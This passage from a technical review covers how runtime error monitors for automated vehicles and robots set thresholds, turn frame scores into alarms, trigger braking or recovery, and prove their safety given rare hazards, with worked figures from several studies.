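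When the engineer does not know the threat, using the other threats helped with balanced F1 but hurt with the geometric mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the better option under each rule. Familiar images with the geometric mean balanced detection and false alarms better than other threats with balanced F1, and the two options did not differ significantly on F1. Dang and colleagues recommend familiar images and the geometric mean when the threat is unknown.

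One case shows what went wrong with the pooled threats. The monitor used the Mahalanobis distance, and the threat was an attack that makes small changes to images. The AUROC was 0.848 throughout, so only the threshold differed:

| Tuning set | Errors missed, geometric mean | False alarms, geometric mean | Errors missed, balanced F1 | False alarms, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | 9% | 32% | 3% | 45% |
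| Plus the actual threat | 12% | 29% | 9% | 32% |
| Plus the eight other threats | 39% | 16% | 6% | 35% |

Some of the other threats produced strange images that the network still classified correctly. Including these images in the tuning set led the geometric-mean rule to a higher threshold, and the monitor missed more than four times as many errors as when it was tuned on familiar images alone. Dang and colleagues chose this case because the tuning set made an unusually large difference, so the difference was smaller in most other cases. Tuning on familiar images alone also worked especially well here, probably because the attacked images closely resembled the originals.

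None of these thresholds would suit a vehicle. At a 32% false alarm rate, the example vehicle would have about 115 false alarms an hour. About a quarter of the test images in this case were errors, and the geometric mean ignores the base rate and the relative harm of misses and false alarms. The finding more likely to carry over is that a few examples of the threat the monitor will face are more useful than many examples of other threats. But this finding comes from classifiers of very small images, and the main analysis compares ranks, which do not show how large the differences were.

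Dang and colleagues hoped to extend the comparison to object detectors. Dario and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same researchers, later built test data that would allow this by applying five corruptions at three severities to 2,212 runway images. However, they set their monitors' limits from training images alone and did not compare tuning sets.

### Carrying a threshold into new conditions

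Later experiments with object detectors support the main finding, though they mostly set thresholds on a detector's own confidence or uncertainty instead of a novelty score. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) adjusts a detector's threshold to the type of image degradation, and tests what happens when one type is missing from the tuning data. Leaving out random noise raised the threshold error only from 0.015 to 0.019, but leaving out frosted-glass distortion raised it from 0.011 to 0.110. In fog, the adjusted threshold was too low, and the extra correct detections did not make up for the added false ones. A fixed threshold set on clean images did slightly better, even when the data used to tune the adjusted threshold included fog.

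*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measured how many objects a detector missed when its threshold was set using data from other conditions. The target was to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. On a second dataset, it missed 25.1% in fog with one threshold for all weather. With separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in each condition.

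In the second dataset, separate thresholds allowed 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image, but meeting the target at night meant accepting 43 to 117. Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the current condition, and the study's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably pick out fog. No threshold could recover the 11% to 18% of objects to which the detector gave no usable score. When the study fixed the penalty for a miss instead of the miss rate, separate weather thresholds brought no real benefit, with total penalties between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold.

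A threshold can also let more errors through even when the miss rate stays the same. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. They ran four networks and rejected detections on which the networks were too uncertain. A wrong detection that passed this check counts as a miss by the monitor.

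A threshold was set in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections among those accepted below 10%. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. The AUROC did not fall (0.844 in clear weather, 0.856 in rain), and the threshold rejected nearly the same proportions of wrong and correct detections as before. The share rose because the detector made more mistakes in rain and these were spread differently over the frames. A monitor with a constant miss rate therefore lets through more failures when the system it monitors gets worse.

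In another test, Patel and Jung took a threshold set on one dataset and applied it to a second, which had a different sensor and a separately trained detector. The AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but the share of wrong detections that passed also rose, from about 8% to about 25%. Uncertainty scores were lower in the second dataset, so the threshold was too high. The same could happen between a simulator and a real camera, so a good AUROC in both would not show that a threshold set in one works in the other.

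The evidence for rain is weaker than it looks from the number of frames, because the halves of the data used to select and test thresholds each had only 9 to 12 rain recordings. When Patel and Jung counted frames as independent, 168 of 240 tests showed whether the limit held, but only 5 did when they counted recordings instead. By their formula, showing that a 10% limit holds takes at least 36 independent recordings, even if none contains an accepted wrong detection. They searched for other LiDAR studies that tested a threshold's limit in a new condition and found none.

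### From near misses to crashes

Near misses can also be used to estimate how often crashes happen. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. An engineer can count every moment when it falls below some cut-off, such as 1.5 seconds, as a near miss, and then use extreme value theory to estimate how many near misses would reach a time to collision of zero. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) traces the use of this method in road safety to work by Songchitruksa and Tarko in 2006. The method needs no crash records, but it assumes that events keep following the same smooth pattern beyond the most extreme ones observed.

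The calculation uses the generalised Pareto curve described earlier. If d is the cut-off in seconds, σ the scale and ξ the shape of the tail, then

chance that a near miss becomes a crash = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Multiplying this chance by the number of near misses per hour gives the crash rate. Suppose the example vehicle has 100 near misses in 1,000 hours, with d = 1.5 and σ = 0.4. If ξ is −0.2, the chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which gives one crash in about 10,000 hours. The engineer has estimated the crash rate from a tenth of the driving needed to expect a single crash.

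However, an estimate of ξ from 100 near misses can easily be off by 0.05. With σ held fixed for simplicity, the results are:

| Estimated ξ | Predicted crash rate |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | one in 2,500 hours |
| −0.20 | one in 10,000 hours |
| −0.25 | one in 655,000 hours |
| −0.30 | never |

In the last row, the fitted curve ends before the time to collision reaches zero. This happened when Liu, Prato and Markkula applied the method to near misses from their simulated junctions. They ran five one-hour simulations of each junction. At one junction, a single fit to all five runs predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two in three years. Fitting each run separately and averaging the predictions gave 0.24 crashes a year, compared with the recorded 0.67.

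The predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates at all five junctions with separate fits, and at three with pooled fits. This is a weak test because the intervals are so wide. One junction had a single crash in three years, so any prediction between 0.01 and 1.86 crashes a year counted as correct. The study's formula, as printed, also leaves out the number of near misses, so a junction with twice as many similar near misses would get the same prediction.

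Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, applied extreme value theory to a 250,000 km field test and got a collision rate in reasonable agreement with rear-end crash statistics. But Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the result depends heavily on how the engineer measures closeness to a crash. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, reports that measures of how close a vehicle came to the point where a crash is unavoidable work better than measures of how close it came to the crash itself. The brake threat number, which compares the braking a driver needs with the braking available, is a measure of the first kind. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation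 of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, use it with field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures.

A model can also fit poorly within the observed range. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fitted a model to near misses recorded by Waymo's vehicles and compared the predicted and observed numbers at several severities. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. The study had no crashes to check the model against, and crashes are even more extreme than the near misses it predicted poorly.

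The assumption of a smooth pattern may be least reliable for automated vehicles. A human driver who brakes late produces near misses of every severity, and sometimes crashes. A vehicle whose detector overlooks a pedestrian may not brake at all, so its ordinary near misses contain little information about that kind of crash. Software that follows fixed rules can also produce patterns the curve doesn't fit. When Liu, Prato and Markkula used a standard rule-based traffic model with its default settings, the times to collision fell into separate clusters, and every prediction was either invalid or zero.

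Even a good extrapolation would not set the monitor's threshold by itself. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis estimates crash risk and does not produce a limit for a control system. The estimate can supply the base rate in the cost rule, but any uncertainty in it makes the threshold uncertain too. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, crash rates between one in 2,500 hours and one in 655,000 hours give best slopes from about 9 to about 2,360.

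The engineer could also estimate the miss rate by fitting separate models to near misses with and without an alarm and comparing the predicted crash rates. But this divides an already small sample and assumes that the monitor reacts to crashes as it does to near misses.

### Deriving narrow threat categories from a hazard analysis

Dang and colleagues suggest that narrower threat categories might work better than a random pool if a safety analysis identifies the relevant ones. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on every threat found by such an analysis, because a monitor may catch errors caused by one threat but miss those caused by another.

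The categories used to choose tuning images have to be specific. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) links a network's poor generalisation to fatal collisions with objects it fails to detect in unseen conditions. That link helps in deciding what matters, but "unseen conditions" is too broad for choosing images.

ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise without any malfunction, offers a more specific starting point. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, engineers first identify hazardous behaviour of the vehicle and then look for the weaknesses and conditions that could cause it. The standard calls these conditions triggering conditions. An engineer could extend the process to set a threshold:

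1. List hazardous behaviours, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. Drop those that are harmless or that people can generally control.
2. For each behaviour, name a weakness in the system and the condition that exposes it. For example, low sun may reduce contrast so much that the detector overlooks pedestrians.
3. Collect or create examples of that condition at several severities, and keep only the ones in which the system fails.
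4. Find the threshold that meets the target miss rate for each condition. Treat two conditions as one category only if a threshold tuned on either also works on the other.
5. Use the lowest of these thresholds if the monitor cannot tell which condition it is in, and measure the false alarms on ordinary driving.
6. Test the threshold on any real examples of the condition, counting separate recordings instead of frames.

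The fifth step can show that a single threshold is impractical. A 10% miss rate requires a threshold of 2.72 for the fog hazards and 0.72 for the trailer hazards. The lower threshold raises about 85 false alarms an hour, compared with about one at the higher threshold. The engineer would do better to handle the trailers another way, such as by training the detector on them or adding a separate monitor.

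The procedure covers only hazards that someone has thought of. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe everything a vehicle might meet, and ISO 21448 requires a separate evaluation of unknown scenarios for that reason. Lists of single conditions also miss dangerous combinations. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking, which are each normal but dangerous together. Conditions also change over time, as they did when electric scooters first appeared on the roads.

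Identifying a threat also makes it less useful for tuning. Dang and colleagues point out that engineers who have examples of a threat will usually add them to the network's training data. If the training works, that threat causes fewer failures, and unidentified threats make up a larger share of the remaining hazards.

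## Turning scores into alarms and alarms into interventions

The example vehicle gets one score per ten-second window, but ten seconds is far too long to wait before braking for a pedestrian. A practical monitor scores every camera frame, perhaps ten a second, and needs a rule for turning those scores into an alarm. Waiting for more frames prevents many false alarms but leaves the vehicle less time to act.

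### Combining scores over time

Many monitors require several scores in a row to exceed the threshold. Suppose 1% of safe frames exceed it. If frames were independent, the chance that three frames in a row would all exceed it would be 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, and the vehicle would have about one false alarm every 28 hours.

But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so glare that raises one score usually raises the next. Suppose a safe frame has a 90% chance of crossing if the previous one did, while the overall share stays at 1%. The chance that three given frames all cross is then 1% × 90% × 90%, or 0.81%. Counting each unbroken run of crossings as one alarm gives these rates:

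| Crossings needed in a row | False alarms if frames were independent | False alarms with correlated frames | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 an hour | 36 an hour | none |
| 3 | one in 28 hours | 29 an hour | 0.2 s |
| 10 | almost never | 14 an hour | 0.9 s |
| 30 | almost never | 1.7 an hour | 2.9 s |

At 30 metres a second, a typical motorway speed, a vehicle covers 87 metres during the longest of these waits. Multiplying error rates gives a far too optimistic estimate of the false-alarm rate. An engineer can get a usable estimate by running the complete rule on ordinary drives and counting the alarms. Functional conformal bands treat a whole robot run as one case for the same reason.

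A k-of-n rule raises an alarm when at least k of the last n scores cross the threshold, even if the crossings aren't consecutive. If each frame of a hazard has an independent 80% chance of crossing, a rule that needs three crossings in a row catches 72% of hazards within five frames, while a three-of-five rule catches 94%. If safe frames are independent too, the three-of-five rule would also trigger in about three times as many safe five-frame stretches. Correlation weakens the benefit here too, because a hazard that looks ordinary in one frame will probably look ordinary in the next.

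These rules ignore how far a score is above the threshold. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) uses that information by adding up the amounts by which scores exceed an allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

total = max(0, previous total + score − allowance).

The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Suppose safe scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a hazard raises the mean to 2, the allowance is 1 and the limit is 5. If frames are independent, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every three hours and an alarm about 0.6 seconds after a hazard begins. A single-frame threshold with the same false alarm rate would take about nine seconds, because only about 1% of frames during the hazard would cross it.

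The CUSUM loses this advantage when scores persist. If each score lasts a full second, a safe second with a score above 1.5 adds more than 5 to the total. That happens in 6.7% of seconds, or about 240 times an hour.

A martingale test accumulates evidence across frames by multiplying it. For each frame, the monitor calculates p, the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, and multiplies a running product, which starts at 1, by a factor such as 0.5/√p. A score with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while the lowest possible score (p = 1) halves it. If the new frames are exchangeable with the calibration frames, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Three scores in a row with p = 0.01 would raise it from 1 to 125. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) describes an earlier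 driving monitor by Cai and Koutsoukos that combined conformal prediction with a martingale.

Normal driving shrinks the product. After ten seconds it is typically about four billionths, and it would then take 15 consecutive scores with p = 0.01 to raise it to 100. An engineer can keep the product from falling below 1, which makes it behave much like a CUSUM, but the guarantee then covers only the average time between false alarms. Both versions of the guarantee fail when frames are correlated.

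Other monitors compare a whole window of recent frames with normal data. SafeML, a method for monitoring classifiers, measures the distance between the distributions of recent and training feature values. One option is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. It can reveal a lens slowly getting dirty even when no single frame stands out. But if a pedestrian appears in only 5 of 100 frames, those frames can shift the curve by at most 0.05. Chance alone produces a gap above about 0.136 in 5% of windows, even if frames are independent. Window comparisons therefore suit lasting changes in conditions much better than sudden hazards.

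### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm can prevent harm only if

scoring time + waiting time + fallback time ≤ time until harm.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 30 metres a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 100 metres ahead, the brakes must engage within 25 metres, or 0.83 seconds. If computing the score takes 0.25 seconds, the combining rule has 0.58 seconds left. That is enough time for a rule that needs three threshold crossings in a row, but not for one that needs ten, even if every frame crosses the threshold.

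With the ten-crossing rule, the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. That is better than 108 km/h, but if the unsafe state is hitting a pedestrian, the late alarm counts as a miss. If a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of hazards but a third of those alarms come too late, its useful detection rate is 60%, and the cost calculation should use that rate.

Other fallbacks need different amounts of time. Slowing from 30 to 20 metres a second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes five seconds and shortens any later emergency stop from 75 metres to 33. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, the vehicle covers 300 metres in that time, so a handover can't help with the pedestrian, though it may work for thickening fog. Pulling over also requires a safe place to stop. Cautious replanning needs a safe plan that stays available while the system decides, which is why Sinha and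 colleagues' drone keeps several available.

The monitor can also delay the system it is supposed to protect. Yuhas and Easwaran studied an emergency braking system in which an object detector and an OOD detector share one small processor. The OOD detector is a separate network, so it does not read the object detector's internal features. Either network can trigger the brakes. If a network misses its deadline, the system discards its result and takes no action.

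They tested the system on images from a driving simulator with added rain, treating rain levels above 10% as OOD. To compare designs, they defined risk as the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity. They gave a missed hazard a severity of 3 because it can cause a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1 because it can cause a rear-end collision.

With a deadline of 250 milliseconds, the best design without an OOD detector had a risk of 0.634. The best combined design had a risk of 0.210 and used the processor no more than that design did. Yuhas and Easwaran call this a 42.3% reduction, but that is the fall in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 67%. To make room for the monitor, the combined design shrank the object detector's images from 192 by 192 pixels to 160 by 160. An alternative OOD detector, which reconstructs the whole image, did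 worse because it often missed its deadline. No combined design was feasible with a deadline of 200 milliseconds, and extending the deadline from 250 to 333 milliseconds did not reduce the risk further.

Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking. At a severity of 1, that means the system braked needlessly on more than a tenth of the test images, or over 1,500 times an hour at four images a second. Yuhas and Easwaran assume that results are independent over time but acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because rain that makes one image OOD will still be there in the next. A car entering heavy rain could get an alarm on almost every image, and an emergency stop would be the wrong response to most of them.

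### Measuring what an intervention costs

Needless stops can do more harm than a monitor prevents. At the detection and false alarm rates first assumed for the example vehicle, the monitor catches 9 hazards and raises 36,000 false alarms in 100,000 hours. Suppose every alarm triggers an emergency stop, and every correct alarm prevents a crash. If more than one needless stop in 4,000 causes an equally bad crash, the monitor makes the vehicle less safe.

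Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that can capture this. They assign each prediction a safety return, which adds up how safe the resulting states are, and a mission return, which adds up progress towards the system's goal. Averaged over all inputs:

- Safety gain = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it.
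- Residual hazard = safety return with a perfect model − safety return with the monitored model.
- Availability cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored model. Safety gain can be negative, for example when needless stops cause more harm than the monitor prevents.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because that would require predicting every consequence of each decision. Researchers therefore use simpler returns on a labelled test set. If every missed error counts as equally harmful and every false alarm as harmless but disruptive, safety gain is the share of all cases that are hits, residual hazard is the share that are misses, and availability cost is the share that are false alarms. For the example vehicle, these shares are 9 in 36 million, 1 in 36 million and 0.1%.

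In this simplified form, safety gain can never be negative, because a false alarm affects only availability. Guerin and colleagues stress that the choice of returns is an assumption about the system that engineers need to justify. The simplified form may be adequate for a robot that can safely stand still, but for a car on a motorway it leaves out one of the main dangers, which is that a false alarm can cause an unsafe stop.

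Dario and colleagues used the simplified measures to compare their runway monitors. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, one checks image statistics such as brightness, and one applies boxes to the runway detector's internal features. On the uncorrupted test images, as shares of all images, the results were:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
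| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The feature monitor was the most efficient of the three, catching about as many errors as each of the others with less than half the false alarms. But it caught only a fifth of the errors and rejected 8% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors and rejected 39% of the correctly handled images. Both figures were close to the sum of the monitors' separate results, so the monitors mostly caught different errors but also mostly raised false alarms on different images.

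The feature monitor did much worse on corrupted images. Under the strongest random noise, the runway detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the feature monitor caught only 6% of those errors. The image-statistics monitor caught all of them by rejecting every image, which reduced the residual hazard to zero but left the aircraft without runway detection.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They scored each image separately, and a crew would be very unlikely to abandon a landing because of one rejected image. The number of interrupted landings would depend on how the system combines scores across images and on whether the aircraft still has time to climb away.

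### RiskMonitor and automatic braking

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies both alarms and the braking that follows them. Its monitor, RiskMonitor, is a supervised collision predictor rather than a novelty score. It attaches to a planner such as VAD, one of the two networks Advani and colleagues audited, without changing the planner.

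The basic version, RiskMonitor-T, is a small network that takes as input the planner's internal features for the car's own plan and for each road user. The stronger version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the distances between the planned path and every road user's predicted path. It scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to its overall estimate, because hitting any one road user counts as a collision. Xiong and colleagues trained both versions on recorded driving, labelling a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of where another road user actually went.

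They tested the monitors on four planners with real drives from nuScenes. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans counted as collisions, and RiskMonitor-G had an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.91 on all four. Xiong and colleagues then grouped consecutive frames into events, so that one dangerous situation counted once however many frames it lasted. They compared the monitors with a simple rule that checks the planned path against the planner's own predictions for other road users. The table gives the range across the four planners:

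| False alarms | RiskMonitor-G | RiskMonitor-T | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 34–54% | 31–44% | 31–44% |
| One a minute | 46–69% | 43–57% | 46–68% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71–84% | 59–70% | 48–75% |

RiskMonitor-G was clearly better than the simple rule in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. At one false alarm every two minutes, it missed about half or more of the collision episodes. Some of the detections may also have come too late for braking, because an episode counted as detected if an alarm occurred at any time from three seconds before it began until it ended.

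The test drives last only 50 minutes in total. A monitor that averages one false alarm an hour would raise about 0.8 in that time, and a monitor that raised none could still have a true rate as high as 3.6 an hour at 95% confidence. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that measuring such rates requires much longer drives. They also chose each threshold to give a set false alarm rate on the same 50 minutes, so the rates in the table are not predictions for new roads.

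Counting events can also hide how long a false alarm lasts. A monitor that never switched off would register just one alarm event per 20-second scene. When Xiong and colleagues lowered the threshold, separate false alarms sometimes merged, so the count fell even though the monitor spent more time in alarm. An operator would also want to know the share of driving time under alarm.

The monitor partly depends on what the planner detects. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. One planner, UniAD, passes only the objects it tracks to its later stages. For UniAD, at a threshold where 10% of safe frames raised an alarm, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of collisions with detected objects but only 18% of those with undetected ones. The drop was much smaller for one of the other planners, and two had no drop.

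To test braking, Xiong and colleagues let UniAD drive in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves. Every scenario puts another road user in the car's way. They set the thresholds by maximising Youden's J on scenes held out from training, then tested on other scenes. The first score to reach the threshold triggered braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and the brakes stayed on until the run ended. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

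| Scenario | No monitor | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

The large fall from 63.9% to 23.7% shows that alarms can come early enough to prevent simulated crashes. Oncoming vehicles remained the hardest case because they close the distance fastest, and stopping does not always help if the other vehicle keeps coming. The weaker version did better in this case, so a higher AUROC did not guarantee fewer collisions. All 1,000 runs with each monitor came from only 14 original scenes, so the exact percentages are less certain than the number of runs suggests.

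Xiong and colleagues did not measure unnecessary stops, and the simulator has no ordinary driving to measure them in. A car that braked to a standstill at the start of every run might also have done well. Of the samples used to train the monitor and set its thresholds, 50.4% counted as collisions, so the thresholds may not suit ordinary roads, where hazards are rare and Youden's J leads to far too many alarms.

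In the threshold-setting data, RiskMonitor-G raised an alarm in 6% to 20% of safe samples at the chosen thresholds, depending on the group of scenes. If the example vehicle's safe windows triggered alarms at the same rates, it would brake needlessly 22 to 71 times an hour. Safe moments in dangerous scenes are presumably harder to classify than ordinary driving, so the real figure could be lower. Xiong and colleagues call the braking rule a proof of concept and suggest braking more gently when the monitor is less confident.

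That suggestion fits the cost rule, because each response can have its own threshold. If a slight slowdown costs a tenth as much as the false alarm assumed earlier, and an emergency stop ten times as much, the vehicle could use two of the settings already worked out for monitor A. It would slow down at the lowest threshold, which gives ten false alarms an hour, and stop at the highest, which gives one every ten hours. The calculation overstates the benefit of slowing down, though, because slowing down prevents only some of the harm.

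### Robots that abort or realign

A robot arm can usually stop without the risk of a rear-end collision that a car faces, so researchers have tried a wider range of responses to alarms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies the robot-control network OpenVLA. Covering part of each image with a black rectangle cut the network's success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren trained a simple probe on its internal features to recognise the steps just before a failure.

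The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, but it raised 3.32 separate warnings per episode with undisturbed images when Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from those same episodes. They calculated the AUROC only within failed episodes, so it didn't measure how the probe behaves when the robot is doing well. The training and test episodes also started from the same states, which probably inflated the AUROC.

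Some of the warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes in the main test. Even if every warning came from a failing episode, each of those episodes would have had about eight. If warnings were instead spread at random, a robot that aborted at the first one would abandon 96% of its undisturbed episodes. Mahato and Ren also tried aborting, repeating an action and sending a dummy action, but they treat these responses as exploratory and point out that none recovers the task.

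Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, built a controller that tries to put the robot back on course. Its score is a Mahalanobis distance on the last internal layer before the arm's movements, calibrated only on successful runs. The threshold is the 95% quantile of scores from held-out successful runs, and three scores in a row must exceed it. A backup rule also triggers after five sustained scores above 90% of the threshold. After an alarm, the controller works as follows:

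1. It searches the recording of the run for the latest usable moment before things went wrong, so that the robot keeps the progress it has made.
2. It lets the robot's network continue from that moment in imagination, using artificial camera images while the real arm stays still.
3. It picks a state from this imagined run just before the arm would touch anything.
4. It works out which displaced objects have to go back for the plan to work.
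5. It moves those objects and the arm, then returns control to the network.

Zhang and colleagues tested a real robot arm by changing the instruction, knocking the arm off course or moving the objects partway through a task. The robot completed 21 of 100 disturbed tasks without the controller and 90 of 100 with it. Collisions and emergency stops by the operator fell from 21 to 5. These results are much stronger evidence for an intervention than a detection rate is, because they include the effects of late alarms and failed recoveries. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from the detector, since the controller adds both detection and recovery.

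The controller is slow. On the real arm, the network produces a new score every 0.8 seconds, so waiting for three consecutive scores above the threshold delays the alarm by at least 1.6 seconds after the first crossing. Planning a recovery then takes a median of 9.7 seconds, realigning the arm another 8.8, and moving an object about 47. These delays are acceptable for an arm above a table but not for a car approaching a pedestrian.

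The detector raised no false alarms in 1,500 simulated runs where the instruction stayed the same, which puts the false alarm rate below about one run in 500 at 95% confidence. But the runs were short, probably totaling only a few hours of movement, and the calibration data came from an overlapping set of simulated starting positions. On the real arm, Zhang and colleagues counted 165 recoveries in 100 episodes with one disturbance each, so at least 65 were repeated or needless. A needless recovery mostly wastes time for this robot, so a sensitive threshold is much easier to justify here than on a vehicle that brakes at every alarm.

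## Testing a monitor when hazards are almost never observed

Once engineers have chosen a score, a threshold, a rule for combining scores and a fallback, they need evidence that the whole arrangement works. The quantity to test is how often a hazard occurs and the monitor fails to handle it:

rate of unhandled hazards = hazard rate × miss rate given a hazard.

An alarm that comes too late counts as a miss. If the example vehicle meets one hazard per 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 10% of hazards, the vehicle has one unhandled hazard per 100,000 hours. This rate does not include any harm from needless stops.

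### What a clean record can prove

Suppose unhandled hazards occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). An engineer who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate at which that chance would be below 5%. Solving e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is

r = 3/T.

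Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show at most one unhandled hazard per 100,000 hours, the example vehicle has to drive 300,000 hours without one, which would take a single vehicle 34 years of continuous driving. Every unhandled hazard during the test makes it longer:

| Unhandled hazards during the test | Hours needed to show at most one per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
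| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 |

A monitor that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. A monitor with a true rate of one unhandled hazard per 200,000 hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without one. Even at one per million hours, the chance is 74%.

Measuring the hazard rate and the miss rate separately takes about as long on the road as measuring the rate of unhandled hazards directly, because both methods depend on the same rare events. If the vehicle meets one hazard per 10,000 hours, a limit of one unhandled hazard per 100,000 hours requires a miss rate of at most 10%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 29 hazards without a miss, or about 290,000 hours of driving. Showing a 5% miss rate takes 59 hazards, or about 590,000 hours, while the rule of three requires 600,000 hours for the equivalent limit of one per 200,000. Measuring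 the miss rate separately helps only if engineers can obtain representative hazards faster than ordinary driving supplies them, for example in a simulator.

The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble future operating hours and are independent of one another. Vehicles that share software can fail together in the same storm, so 1,000 vehicles driving for 300 hours each provide weaker evidence than 300,000 independent hours would.

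Counting correct alarms is also difficult. When an alarm triggers braking, engineers can't see whether harm would have followed without it. They can run the monitor silently while a safety driver supervises, but if the driver brakes, they still can't see what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to reconstruct each event and judge whether it would have led to harm.

### Miles needed and miles driven

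*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This would take a fleet of 100 vehicles about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

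Showing an improvement takes far longer. If the vehicles have 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for even a 50% chance of passing the test. An 80% chance requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

These last figures rely on a bell-curve approximation, which Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, argues is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for a 20% improvement, because 5 billion miles would include about 43 deaths, and an exact calculation adds only about 2% to the distance. But the approximation fails for large improvements. If the vehicles had 90% fewer deaths, the formula behind the 5 billion figure would give about 31 million miles, although even a record with no deaths needs 275 million.

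By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Waymo reports that this is not enough to compare fatal crashes separately with those of human drivers in the same areas. But it had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 expected from its benchmark for average human drivers, and chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. Driving after launch has therefore established a large reduction in serious injuries, although Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving could not establish the death rate before launch.

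The 271.3 million miles are weaker evidence about any particular monitor because they cover many software releases. Waymo pools the releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Crash-free miles on earlier releases provide no information about a fault introduced in the latest one, and crashes caused by a fault that has since been fixed make the latest release look worse than it is. At five million miles a week, a company would have to keep one release unchanged for 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles.

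Crash totals also describe the vehicle as a whole. A low crash rate could mean that the monitor catches nearly everything, or that the driving software rarely needs it.

A clean test is weak evidence about a fleet that runs for ten times as many hours. Suppose the example vehicle passes its 300,000-hour test and a company then runs 1,000 such vehicles for 3,000 hours a year each. At the highest rate the test allows, the fleet would have 30 unhandled hazards in its first year. Even if only one hazard went unhandled across the test and that first year, and it was equally likely to occur in any hour, there would be a 91% chance that it came after the test.

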